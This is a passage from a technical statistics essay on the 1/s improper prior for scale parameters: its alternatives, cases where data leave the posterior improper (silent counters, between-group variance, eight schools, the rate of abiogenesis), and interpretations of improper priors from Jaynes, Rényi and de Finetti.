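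Berger and colleagues also require an improper prior to be a good stand-in for the proper priors obtained by cutting it off. They measure the distance between the posteriors given by each cut-off prior and by the full prior, and require this distance, averaged over possible data, to shrink to zero as the limits widen. The 1/s prior meets this condition with a single observation for most scale families, including exponential waiting times.

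However, a reference prior is uninformative only relative to a model and a question. With several unknowns, the method treats one as the parameter of interest and the rest as nuisance parameters, and different orderings of the parameters generally give different priors. For the pairs of readings, taking s as the parameter of interest gives the prior 1/s, and the posterior then converges to the true value.

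An information-based method proposed by the economist Arnold Zellner also shows how much can depend on such choices. It balances the information in an observation against the information in the prior, and the resulting prior is e^(−H), where H is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the data's distribution. For normal errors, H is ln s plus a constant, so the prior is 1/s. But the method is not invariant under a change of parameter. If we apply it to the variance v = s², it gives v^(−1/2) as a density for v, which is the flat prior on s. The method therefore gives 1/s only if we have already chosen to describe the errors by s or, as with unit-free ratios, by some equally suitable parameter.

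 Applied to ln s, the same method gives 1/s².

### Piling up proper priors

*Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2001) derives 1/s using only proper priors. Someone unsure of a scale might give it an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, give that rate an exponential distribution with another unknown rate, and so on for N levels, fixing only the last rate. Each level multiplies or divides the scale by an independent random factor, so the levels form a random walk on a logarithmic axis. After 100 levels, the prior for the original scale has a standard deviation of about 5.6 decades. As N grows, the prior becomes flat in ln s over any fixed range, and so approaches 1/s.

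The limit does not depend on the exponential form, but it requires the steps in ln s to average zero. If each step is normal with mean m and variance v, the limit is s^(m/v − 1), which is the flat prior on s when m = v. The argument therefore relies on the assumption, which Jeffreys also made, that an ignorant person has no reason to favour either end of the scale.

### Proper substitutes

Most people who want a proper prior for a scale choose a single distribution instead of a hierarchy. We can see what such a distribution adds to 1/s by writing its density as 1/s times another factor. Where the factor is flat, the prior behaves like 1/s. Where it rises or falls like a power of s, we can express its slope as a number of observations, as before. A factor that falls like 1/s counts as plus one observation, and a factor that rises like s counts as minus one. This local count is useful because,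 in Sweeting and Jewson's approximation, only the slope of the log prior near the best estimate affects the calibration of predictions.

| Prior | Factor multiplying 1/s | Count at very small s | Count at very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) on s² | s^(−2ε) e^(−ε/s²) | negative without limit | +2ε |
| Half-Cauchy, scale A | s/(A² + s²) | −1 | +1 |
| Log-normal, median M | exp(−(ln(s/M))²/(2τ²)) | slowly more negative | slowly more positive |
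| Log-Cauchy, median 1 | 1/(1 + (ln s)²) | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| Exponential, rate r | s e^(−rs) | −1 | grows in proportion to s |

Software long used an inverse-gamma prior on the variance s² by default, with both parameters set to a tiny ε, often 0.001. At the upper end, this adds almost nothing to 1/s. With ε = 0.001 and s in milligrams, it gives a 97% probability that the typical error is more than a kilogram. At the lower end, it adds a floor near √ε, about 0.03 in whatever unit the technicians use. The prior is equivalent to 0.002 readings with a sum of squares of 0.002.

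If the technicians record their five errors in milligrams, the prior barely changes SS, raising it from 5 to 5.002. If they record the same errors in grams, the prior raises SS from 0.000005 to 0.002005, and the median of s is about 21 mg instead of 1.07 mg. A prior that looks negligible can thus overwhelm the data because of the choice of unit, which cannot happen with 1/s. *Justify my love* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, calls for consigning such priors to the "dustbin of history".

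The half-Cauchy distribution is the positive half of a Cauchy curve centred on zero. It is nearly flat in s below its scale A and falls like 1/s² above it, so it adds information at both ends. It puts 87% of its probability within a factor of ten of A, which is a fairly strong assumption about the size of s. As A becomes very large, the half-Cauchy approaches the flat prior on s, not the 1/s prior. After one reading that is off by 1 mg, a half-Cauchy prior with A = 1,000 mg gives s a median of about 31 mg, compared with 1.48 mg under 1/s.

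In *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, Polson and Scott (2011) recommend the half-Cauchy as a default where a proper prior is necessary, chiefly for variance between groups. They say that the 1/s prior "poses no practical issues" for ordinary measurement error. They object to the inverse-gamma because its density vanishes at zero, which pushes the estimate upwards even when the data are compatible with no variation. The half-Cauchy's density at zero is positive and finite.

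The half-Cauchy's upper end has drawn more criticism. *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter* (2016) argues that the usual values of A put far too much probability on implausibly large scales in regressions with many predictors. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) reports that Gelman's blog had by then come to favour a half-normal distribution, whose tail falls off much faster. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, mostly gave less bias than inverse-gamma priors, but the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

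A wide log-normal distribution stays closer to 1/s, because it is a bell curve in ln s and a wide bell curve is almost level near its centre. With a standard deviation of three decades, it counts as only 0.14 observations at a thousand times its median. Both ends eventually fall faster than any power of s, so the mean is finite, but it is about 20 billion times the median and therefore useless as a typical value.

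The log-Cauchy distribution is the proper density with the factor 1/(1 + (ln s)²) from the earlier example. Its tails are the closest to 1/s of any in the table, but it encodes more near the middle. It counts as a full observation at 2.7 times its median, and the count shrinks only far from the median, reaching 0.14 six decades away. A wider version, with a larger constant in place of the 1 in the denominator, is flatter in the middle.

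Penalised-complexity priors start from a simpler model and make departures from it less probable at a constant rate. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue, Martins and colleagues, 2014) applies this to the size of a random effect, where the simpler model has no effect (s = 0). The result is an exponential distribution for s. The user sets its rate by naming a large value and the probability of exceeding it. If the technicians allow a 1% probability that s is above 10 mg, the median is 1.5 mg. This prior is flat in s near zero, and it adds more information about large values of s than any other prior in the table.

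Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that ideas such as the "base model" are conceptual rather than mathematical, and doubt that they provide a new foundation for reference priors. The objection is strong for the balance, because a balance with no error is not a natural starting point, though zero is a sensible one for an effect that may well be absent.

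### Rissanen's prior for whole numbers

For an unknown whole number n, such as the number of trams in a town, the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen found a proper prior that stays close to 1/n. He derived it in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length* (1983) from the problem of sending a number as a string of zeros and ones.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits. But the receiver also has to know where the number ends, so the sender must first give the number of digits, which takes about log₂ log₂ n more. The length of that message needs announcing too, and so on. The total code length is

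L(n) = log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + … + log₂ c,

where the sum includes only the positive terms and c is about 2.865. Rissanen takes 2^(−L(n)) as the prior probability of n. The first term alone would give 1/n, whose total is infinite. The remaining terms, which are the cost of saying where the number ends, reduce the probabilities just enough for them to add up to 1.

Rissanen's prior differs only slightly from 1/n at large n. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, it falls by a factor of about 3,400, compared with 1,000 for 1/n. It is much more definite about small n, giving a probability of 35% to n = 1 and 74% to the numbers from 1 to 16. After the traveller sees tram number 100, Rissanen's prior gives a median of about 167 trams, compared with 200 under 1/n, and lowers the probability of more than 1,000 trams from 10% to 5%. It also makes the posterior mean finite after a single tram, at roughly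 2,300.

Kass and Wasserman find the step from code lengths to prior probabilities poorly motivated. They also raise the difficulty that every proper prior puts nearly all of its probability below some finite number, because its probabilities add up to 1. One reason for using an improper prior is to avoid being almost certain in advance that the value lies in any such finite range.

How much this difficulty matters depends on where the range ends. Rissanen's prior puts about 13% of its probability above 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, so its upper limit will not constrain anyone in practice. The log-normal prior with a standard deviation of three decades puts 95% of its probability within about six decades of its median. For the technicians' balance, that interval covers every plausible value if the median is anywhere near the middle of the instrument's range. However, the technicians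 have to choose a median for the log-normal prior, which 1/s does not require.

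## When do the data fail to settle the matter?

The 1/s prior spares the technicians from choosing a median or limits for s, as long as their data make both very small and very large values improbable. Some data make only one end of the scale improbable, which leaves the posterior improper. If the likelihood levels off at a positive value L₀ as s gets small, anyone who still wants probabilities has to cut the prior off at a lower limit a. The mass between a and some small value b is then about L₀ ln(b/a), while the mass above b is a fixed number M, so

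P(s > b) = M / (M + L₀ ln(b/a)).

This probability approaches zero as a does, whatever the data. It falls slowly because a appears only inside a logarithm. Two analysts who choose different limits may get answers that differ by a factor of two or three, and the effect of the limit is easy to miss because neither answer looks absurd.

### No events

A radiation counter that stays silent for a time T is the simplest case. With the 1/λ prior for its click rate, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λT)/λ, which has infinite mass near zero, so the answers depend on where we cut it off:

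| Lower limit on λT | Probability that λT exceeds 0.1 | Median of λT | 95% upper bound on λT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 29% | 0.024 | 0.79 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14% | 0.00075 | 0.43 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7% | 0.00000075 | 0.17 |

If T is an hour, the three limits correspond to one click in six weeks, in 114 years and in 114 million years. An observer who knows nothing about the source has no reason to prefer any of them. After a single click, by contrast, the probability that λT exceeds 0.1 would lie between 90.4% and 90.6% under all three.

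The upper bounds in the table come mostly from the prior. A source with λT = 0.17 stays silent 84% of the time, so an hour of silence is hardly evidence against it. The probability of silence falls to 5% only when λT reaches 3.0, which is also the 95% upper bound from a flat prior on λ. The 1/√λ prior from Jeffreys's general rule gives a bound of 1.9. Both priors give a proper posterior without a lower limit on λ, but the posterior probability that λT exceeds 0.1 is 90% with the flat prior and 65% with the 1/√λ prior, so a proper posterior doesn't mean that the data have settled the question.

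Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, defend the improper posterior as it stands. They use Alfréd Rényi's 1955 axioms, which take probabilities conditional on events of finite mass as basic and allow the total mass to be infinite. Under these axioms, e^(−λT)/λ is a legitimate summary of the evidence. The ranges of λT from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 1 to 10 had equal mass before the silence, and afterwards the lower range has ten times as much. The observer can also use the improper posterior as the prior for the next hour. I think this is a fair account of what the observer has learned, but it gives no probability that λT exceeds 0.1 unless the observer first assumes some finite range for λ.

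### Variation between groups

The same failure occurs in a common kind of analysis, where the unknown scale is the spread of quantities that we can measure only with error. Suppose the laboratory buys five balances of one model. Each reads too high or too low by its own constant offset, which the technicians measure with a standard error of 1 mg. They want to know the standard deviation τ of the true offsets across all balances of this model.

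The measured offsets vary with variance 1 + τ², because measurement error adds to the real differences. Let SS be the sum of their squared deviations from their average. With a flat prior on the model's average offset, the likelihood for τ is proportional to

(1 + τ²)^(−2) exp(−SS/(2(1 + τ²))).

At τ = 0 this equals e^(−SS/2), which is positive for any data. Measurement error alone could have produced the scatter, however large it is, so the data never completely exclude τ = 0. The prior 1/τ has infinite mass near τ = 0, so the posterior is improper for any number of balances. For the typical error s of one balance, by contrast, a single nonzero error excludes s = 0.

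The table gives the probability that τ exceeds 0.1 mg for three possible sets of data:

| SS (mg²) | 1/τ cut off at 10⁻³ mg | 1/τ cut off at 10⁻⁶ mg | 1/τ cut off at 10⁻¹² mg | Flat prior on τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 18% | 9% | 93% |
| 12 | 70% | 48% | 29% | 99% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, the scatter is what measurement error would produce on average if the five offsets were identical, and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. In the second row, identical offsets would produce at least this much scatter only 1.7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the technicians would report a real difference between the balances, but the choice of cut-off still moves the answer from 70% to 29%. This is because a spread of 1.4 mg fits those data only six times as well as no spread at all, and extending the prior a few more factors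 of ten towards zero is enough to offset that.

In the third row, a spread of 3 mg fits the data over 600,000 times as well as no spread. The posterior is still improper, but the lower limit would have to be as low as about 10^(−295,000) mg for half of the probability to lie near zero.

Kass and Wasserman draw the same distinction. When the likelihood has a sharp peak away from zero, they call the impropriety "a mere technicality that may be ignored", because any reasonable cut-off gives nearly the same interval for τ. When the likelihood has a mild peak at zero, analysts often replace 1/τ with a proper but very wide prior, such as a normal distribution for ln τ with a large variance. The posterior is then proper, but any change in that variance changes its 95% interval. They add that this situation is common in practice, and that an improper posterior does not always cause visible numerical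 trouble. An analyst who switches to a wide proper prior may therefore lose the one warning that the data contain little information about τ.

Jeffreys's general rule does give a proper posterior here, as Kass and Wasserman note, if one applies it to the distribution of the measured offsets. The prior is then proportional to τ/(1 + τ²), and for SS = 4 mg² the posterior probability that τ exceeds 0.1 mg is 99%. But the 1 in this formula is the variance of the measurement error, so the prior again depends on the experiment.

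### Eight schools

Gelman showed the effect in well-known data from eight American schools, each of which ran a separate experiment on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, scored from 200 to 800 points. The standard deviation of the true coaching effects between schools, τ, determines how far to trust each school's own result. If τ is small, the differences between the schools' results are mostly noise, and the analysis pulls every school's estimate strongly towards the common average.

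With a flat prior on τ, the posterior supported a range of values below 20 points, with a slight tail beyond. Gelman then tried the inverse-gamma prior on τ², the former software default, which approaches 1/τ as its parameter ε goes to zero. With ε = 1, the posterior nearly matched the prior, which is concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points. The likelihood is almost flat over that range, so the data had little influence on the result. Reducing ε to 0.001, which was meant to make the prior less informative, produced an even sharper peak near zero. No value of ε is small enough to be safe, because the posterior becomes improper in the limit as ε goes to zero.

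Gelman's remedy is a flat prior on τ, which has only a finite mass near zero. Its mass is infinite at large τ, so it needs at least three groups to give a proper posterior, and a flat prior on τ² needs four. With only the first three schools, the flat prior on τ gave a posterior with unreasonably large values in its upper tail. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of that tail and changed the lower end little. Gelman therefore recommended the flat prior for about five groups or more, and the half-Cauchy or a similar prior for fewer. The flat prior overestimates τ on average, which Gelman accepts as unavoidable for a quantity that can't be negative. With few groups, though, the analyst has to judge how large τ could realistically be, and Gelman chose 25 from knowledge of the test.

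Gao and You (2026), in *Variance or Standard Deviation?*, compared the flat priors on τ and on τ² when the number of groups is very large. In their model, d unknown means each have one measurement with error variance 1, and the estimates shrink towards zero by an amount that depends on the prior for τ. They judged each prior by the expected total squared error of its estimates:

- If the sum of the squared true means stays bounded as d grows, the total error exceeds that sum by 1 under the flat prior on τ and by 2 under the flat prior on τ².
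- The advantage reverses when the sum reaches about 2.08√d, or about 93 for 2,000 means.
- For much stronger signals the two priors are practically equivalent.

An advantage of one unit is small, since the raw measurements of 2,000 means have an expected total error of 2,000. Gao and You consider priors of the form τ^(c−1), where c = 1 gives the flat prior on τ and c = 2 gives the flat prior on τ². They exclude c = 0, which would give the 1/τ prior. As c approaches 0 for fixed data, the posterior concentrates at τ = 0 and the estimate of every mean approaches zero, regardless of the measurements.

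### How often does life arise?

Astronomers have argued for years over a question with the same structure, which is how easily life arises from non-living matter (abiogenesis). Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many have concluded that abiogenesis happens easily under such conditions. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began, and evolution then took billions of years to produce observers. If evolution always takes about that long, every observer will find that life on their planet began early, even if life hardly ever begins.

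Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put this argument into a formula. They assumed that life arises at random at a constant rate λ per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. Let t₁ be the time within which it did arise here and t₂ the time within which it had to arise for us to exist by now. The likelihood is

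(1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂)).

The likelihood approaches 1 for large λ and t₁/t₂ for small λ, because if life arose only once, by a rare accident, it is equally likely to have done so at any moment in the available time. The likelihood is therefore level at both ends, and the data exclude neither very high nor very low rates. They can favour high rates by at most a factor of t₂/t₁. This factor is 1.1 for Spiegel and Turner's conservative dates and 15 for their optimistic dates (t₁ = 0.2 and t₂ = 3 billion years). It is 300 in a hypothetical case they also tried, in which life began within 10 million years, though there is no direct evidence for this.

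They then tried three priors. One was flat in λ, one was flat in 1/λ (the average waiting time for life to appear) and one was log-uniform, which they preferred because it expresses ignorance of even the order of magnitude. The upper limit was 1,000 per billion years. The lower limits of 10⁻³, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²² correspond roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe. With the optimistic dates, their formula gives these probabilities that λ is below 1 per billion years:

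| Prior | Lower limit on λ | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat in λ | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| log-uniform | 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| log-uniform | 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| log-uniform | 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| flat in 1/λ | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Spiegel and Turner report about 12% for the second row, where direct integration gives 9%. The data hardly change the first and last priors. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded in 2002 that life is probably not rare on Earth-like planets, and Spiegel and Turner trace this result to an implicit prior that is flat in λ at low rates. The data do change the log-uniform prior, but the result depends on both its lower and upper limits. Raising the upper limit to a million per billion years would reduce the 9% to 4%.

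Spiegel and Turner concluded that life's early start is encouraging but consistent with life being extremely rare. Brewer (2008) had reached much the same view in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*. A second origin of life, independent of ours, would be much stronger evidence, because our existence did not depend on it. If life had also arisen separately on Mars within half a billion years, the likelihood would gain a factor of 1 − e^(−λ/2), which approaches zero at low rates. By the same calculation, the probability that λ is below 1 would then be about 1% for each of the three lower limits. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compared possible new evidence by how much it would change the posterior. They found that an even earlier date for life on Earth can add almost nothing once the time life took to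 start is much shorter than the waiting time at the prior's upper limit.

### Kipping's reply

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to remove the dependence on the prior. Spiegel and Turner had fixed the minimum time that intelligence needs to evolve, whereas Kipping inferred the rate at which intelligence evolves along with λ. For the log-uniform prior, Kipping chose an upper limit that gave even odds on whether life would usually arise if Earth's history ran again, but moving the lower limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ per billion years still changed the posterior.

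Kipping then put the prior on the fraction f of such reruns in which life would arise. Haldane's prior for f gave an improper posterior, so Kipping used the prior from Jeffreys's general rule, 1/√(f(1 − f)), which is proper and needs no limits. This removes the arbitrary cut-off but makes a strong assumption. At low rates f is proportional to λ, so the prior puts very little probability on extremely small λ. It gives a probability of only about 2% that f is below 0.1%, which someone who suspects that life arose just once in the galaxy would not accept.

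Kipping's main result avoids a prior on the rates by comparing only two extremes, a rate so high that life starts almost at once and a rate so low that life is a rare accident. Suppose intelligence is slow to evolve, which is the least favourable case for the hypothesis that life starts quickly. Let T be the total time Earth stays habitable and t the time by which the first evidence of life appears.

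- If life is fast, only the arrival of intelligence is a matter of luck. It could have come at any time in T and came within a window of length t, which has probability t/T.
- If life is slow, both waiting times are a matter of luck. The possible pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2 and the observed pairs a square of area t², so the probability is 2t²/T².

The ratio of the two probabilities is T/(2t), as long as the square fits inside the triangle. With T = 5.3 billion years, the odds that life starts quickly were at least 2.8 to 1 using undisputed microfossils, and 8.7 to 1 using disputed carbon traces in older rock. The same data slightly favoured intelligence being rare, by about 3 to 2.

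The odds in favour of a rapid start to life rose when a 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put the new minimum at 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The odds stayed at or above 10 to 1 for any future lifespan of the biosphere, even if an unknown civilisation had already existed in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago. Kipping cautioned that the result depends on the new date being correct, and that conditions like the early Earth's may be rare, in which case life would be rare too.

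The factor of 13 is stronger evidence than the earlier dates gave, but it does not answer Spiegel and Turner's objection that the final probability still depends on the prior. They showed this even with the factor of 15 they obtained from their optimistic dates. A factor of 13 gives odds of 13 to 1 only for someone who thought fast and slow life equally probable beforehand. Under the log-uniform prior with a lower limit of 10⁻²², three decades lie above a rate of 1 per billion years and 22 lie below it, so the prior odds of fast life are 3 to 22. Multiplying these by 13 gives roughly 39 to 22, or less than 2 to 1 in favour of fast life.

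Others question how to write the likelihood. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) derive it from the probability that an observer with exactly our memories exists somewhere and the probability that this observer, out of all those who exist, is the one asking. They too conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. I think that is right on the evidence from Earth alone, because the data can shift the odds by a factor of about ten and reasonable priors differ by more than that.

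### Many unknowns at once

When there are many unknowns, the likelihood can also grow without limit at one end. In *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models*, Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026) estimate which of many variables depend directly on one another, using a 1/scale prior for the scale of each variable. When observations outnumber variables, the posterior density has a highest point, which can serve as an estimate. When there are fewer observations than variables, the density grows without bound. Some combination of the variables then shows no scatter in the sample, so the data cannot exclude a scale of zero for it, just as two identical readings of a stone could not exclude s = 0. They therefore define their estimate as the output of a fixed procedure instead of as the highest point.

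A proper posterior doesn't guarantee that the data settle the matter either. Suppose the technicians measure the offsets of 100 balances, each with a standard error of 1 mg, and put a flat prior on every offset. For any single balance this is harmless, because the 95% interval contains the true offset 95% of the time. But suppose they then want to estimate the sum of the squared true offsets, to see how inaccurate the balances are overall.

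Let Y be the sum of the squared measurements and n the number of balances. Each posterior has variance 1, so the posterior mean of a squared offset is the squared measurement plus 1, and the posterior mean of the sum of the squared offsets is Y + n. But measurement error makes Y exceed the true sum by n on average, so the unbiased estimate is Y − n, which is 2n lower than the posterior mean.

With n = 100 and Y = 150 mg², the posterior mean is 250 mg² and the unbiased estimate is 50 mg². The 200 mg² gap is about seven times the posterior standard deviation of about 28 mg². If the true sum were 250 mg², Y would be about 350 mg² with a standard deviation of 35, and the observed 150 would be almost six standard deviations too low. Kass and Wasserman cite a proof by Charles Stein that, under mild conditions, the coverage of a one-sided interval for the sum tends to zero as n grows, whatever the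 interval's stated probability.

This happens because 100 flat priors together are very informative about the overall size of the offsets. In 100 dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume, and the prior mass inside it, by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Proper but wide priors give almost the same result. If each offset has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 mg, the posterior mean of the sum is still 249.96 mg².

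It helps to let the data determine how widely the offsets vary. If the offsets come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown spread τ, the measurements have variance 1 + τ², so an average square of 1.5 mg² suggests that τ² is about 0.5 mg². With that value, the posterior mean of the sum is 50 mg², the same as the unbiased estimate. The technicians then need a prior for τ, and 1/τ would again give an improper posterior. But with 100 balances, this value of τ fits the data over 100 times as well as τ = 0, so the choice of prior matters much less than it did with five.

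## Can an improper prior describe what someone believes?

With 100 balances, the data mostly determine what the technicians conclude. Before the first reading of a single balance, they have only their prior, and 1/s does not define a probability that s is below 5 mg. Someone who believes something about s can usually say how probable it is, or at least which bets on it they would accept, so it is unclear whether 1/s can describe anyone's beliefs. The answer depends on what we take its infinite total to mean, and statisticians have proposed at least six interpretations.

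### An idealisation

The simplest answer is that 1/s idealises an ordinary belief. Jaynes held that in any real problem, ignorance of scale covers only a finite range. On this view, the technicians really believe something like the log-uniform distribution between 0.1 mg and a kilogram, and 1/s is the same belief without those limits. Jaynes thought that rejecting complete ignorance because nobody is ever in that state would be as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist.

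After one reading, 1/s is a very close approximation to the belief. If the balance is off by 1 mg, leaving out the limits on s changes the probability of any statement about s by less than one in a million. But before the reading, or when a counter records no counts, the probabilities depend on the limits, so 1/s omits an important part of the belief.

Limits on indifference to scale are also hard to explain. If multiplying s by ten never changed what the technicians know, then doing it thirty times wouldn't either. Jaynes conceded that rescalings of limited size do not strictly form a group, which means that two permitted rescalings can combine into a forbidden one. The technicians' indifference must end somewhere, but the formula 1/s does not specify where.

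### Raw material for a realistic prior

Jaynes preferred a second interpretation, in which 1/s is an ingredient for making a prior. The recipe is the principle of maximum entropy: of all the distributions that agree with what we know, choose the one with the greatest entropy. For a finite list of possibilities, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is greatest when they are all equally probable. For a continuous unknown, the obvious counterpart, −∫ p ln p ds, gives different results for s and s². Jaynes therefore measured entropy relative to a base measure m(s):

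H = −∫ p(s) ln[p(s)/m(s)] ds.

This quantity, H, does not depend on how we describe the unknown. If the technicians know the average of some function f(s), the distribution with the greatest H is proportional to m(s) e^(λf(s)), with λ chosen to match that average. If they know only the limits of s, the distribution is proportional to m(s) between those limits and zero outside them. The base measure m(s) is therefore the prior of someone who knows nothing else. Jaynes used 1/s as the base measure for a scale.

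If the technicians know the average and variance of ln s, the result is a log-normal distribution. If they know only that the average of s is 5 mg, the method fails, because e^(λs)/s has infinite mass near zero for every λ. If s also has a lower limit of 0.001 mg, the method works and gives a 67% probability that s is below 1 mg. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ mg raises that probability to 78%. A flat base measure would need no lower limit and would give 18%.

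So a lot depends on the base measure, and Kass and Wasserman object that choosing one is almost as hard as choosing a prior. They also report the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's criticism of maximum entropy. Suppose we know only that a die's average score is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the die has come up odd, Bayes' theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we instead add "odd" to the constraints, keep the average at 3.5 and maximise entropy again, their probabilities are about 22%, 32% and 47% respectively. Users therefore have to decide which facts to treat as data and which as constraints.

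Even under this interpretation, the 1/s prior does not describe what someone believes. Jaynes wrote that such a prior "does not strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge".

### A limit of proper priors

Many statisticians justify an improper prior as the limit of proper ones. *Approximation of improper priors* defines this limit without referring to any data. A sequence of proper priors p₁, p₂, … converges to 1/s if there are positive constants a₁, a₂, … such that aₙpₙ approaches 1/s over every bounded range that stays away from zero. Rescaling by these constants is allowed because a constant factor in a prior never affects the posterior. The limit is unique up to such a factor and is the same whether we work with s or s², and every improper prior is the limit of some sequence of proper priors.

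The limit retains very little of the priors that lead to it. Gamma distributions, with density proportional to s^(a−1) e^(−bs), approach 1/s as a and b both go to zero. Their mean is a/b and their variance a/b². These four, all with a = 10⁻⁶, come from four different sequences that converge to 1/s:

| b | Mean (mg) | Standard deviation (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000,000 | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,000 |
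| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The mean and variance both shrink to zero in the sequence behind the last row, although people often assume that a vague prior must have a large variance. All four priors are bizarre as beliefs about a balance. Each gives a probability of more than 99.9% that s is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ mg, and only about two in a million that it lies between 1 and 10 mg. As with the log-uniform priors, the probability of any range between two fixed positive values goes to zero along every sequence that converges to 1/s. This is not visible in the limit because the constants aₙ grow just fast enough to compensate.

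Suppose that rescaled proper priors rise steadily towards 1/s, as log-uniform priors do when their limits widen. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) prove in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference* that the posteriors from these priors then converge to the posterior under 1/s, for any data that make that posterior proper. This result holds for each data set separately. Convergence on average over the data is a stricter requirement, and it bears on whether improper priors are consistent.

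If an improper prior gives an improper posterior, the limit of the posteriors from proper priors that approach it can be as strange as those priors. The proper prior θ^(1/n − 1) (1 − θ)^(1/n − 1) approaches Haldane's prior for a proportion θ as n grows. After a single failure, the posterior mean of θ is 1/(n + 2), which goes to zero, so in the limit one failure would convince us that success is impossible.

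Limits of this kind therefore justify using 1/s to calculate posteriors, but they do not make it a belief, because the technicians could not hold any of the proper priors far along the sequence.

### Ratios without a total

Alfréd Rényi's theory, which Taraldsen and colleagues extend to improper posteriors, does without a total. Its basic quantities are probabilities on a condition, and the condition must have a mass that is finite and above zero:

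P(A given B) = (mass of the part of A inside B) / (mass of B).

Under the 1/s prior, the probability that s lies between 1 and 10 mg is 1/2 given that it lies between 1 and 100 mg, and 1/4 given that it lies between 0.1 and 1,000 mg. These probabilities must be consistent with each other, and they are, because the range from 1 to 100 mg has probability 1/2 under the wider condition, and 1/4 divided by 1/2 is the 1/2 found under the narrower one. Rényi proved that every family of conditional probabilities that is consistent in this way comes from a single weighting. The family determines that weighting only up to a constant factor, so 1/s and 700/s represent the same state of belief.

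On this account, the technicians do have beliefs about s, but only conditional ones. They are disposed to spread their confidence evenly over the orders of magnitude once they learn the lower and upper limits on s. The theory also has practical uses. In a study of tropical butterflies with sparse data, the posterior was improper, and the researchers calculated it on separate intervals and then joined the pieces.

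Under Rényi's theory, however, the technicians have no unconditional beliefs about s, so if they had to decide today whether to keep the balance or send it back, they would have no probability to use. Knowing that s is below a kilogram wouldn't help, because the theory doesn't allow conditioning on a range over which the prior's integral is infinite.

### A total of 1 with nothing in the middle

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti kept the total probability at 1 and gave up countable additivity instead. A finitely additive probability only has to add up correctly over finitely many pieces, so it can give each decade of s probability zero while all the decades together have probability 1. Any range between two positive bounds then has probability zero, and s falls below the lower bound or above the upper one with probability 1.

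A finitely additive probability can also be the limit of a sequence of proper priors. If the probabilities those priors give an event converge, the finitely additive limit gives the event the value they converge to. As the bounds of the log-uniform priors widen, the probability that s is above 1 mg can converge to 1/2 or to 2/3, depending on how fast each bound moves. These are different finitely additive beliefs, but the improper limit is 1/s in both cases. Most sequences also have many finitely additive limits, and the proof that one exists relies on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write one down in full.

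Since the same sequence of proper priors can have both improper and finitely additive limits, several authors tried to connect the two. *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2019) showed that the connection fails. Given any improper prior and any sequence of proper priors whose probability tends to zero in every bounded range, one can construct a second sequence that converges to that improper prior and has the same finitely additive limits as the first.

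Applied to the balance, their construction starts with the log-uniform prior between 10⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ mg. The middle part, from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ mg, holds only 1% of the probability. Rearranging that 1% so that it is flat in s instead of ln s changes no event's probability by more than 1%. If we widen the outer limits and let the middle part grow more slowly, the rearranged share shrinks to zero, so the finitely additive limits stay the same. But the middle part eventually covers any given value, so the improper limit is now the flat prior instead of 1/s.

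The difference matters as soon as there are data. After two readings that each miss by 1 mg, the original sequence gives a posterior median of 1.20 mg for s, and the rearranged one gives 2.10 mg. De Finetti's interpretation gives the technicians an unconditional belief with a total probability of 1, but this finitely additive belief specifies only how the probability divides between the two ends of the range. It does not include the improper prior's 1/s shape in between, which the technicians use to calculate their posterior.

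### A convention

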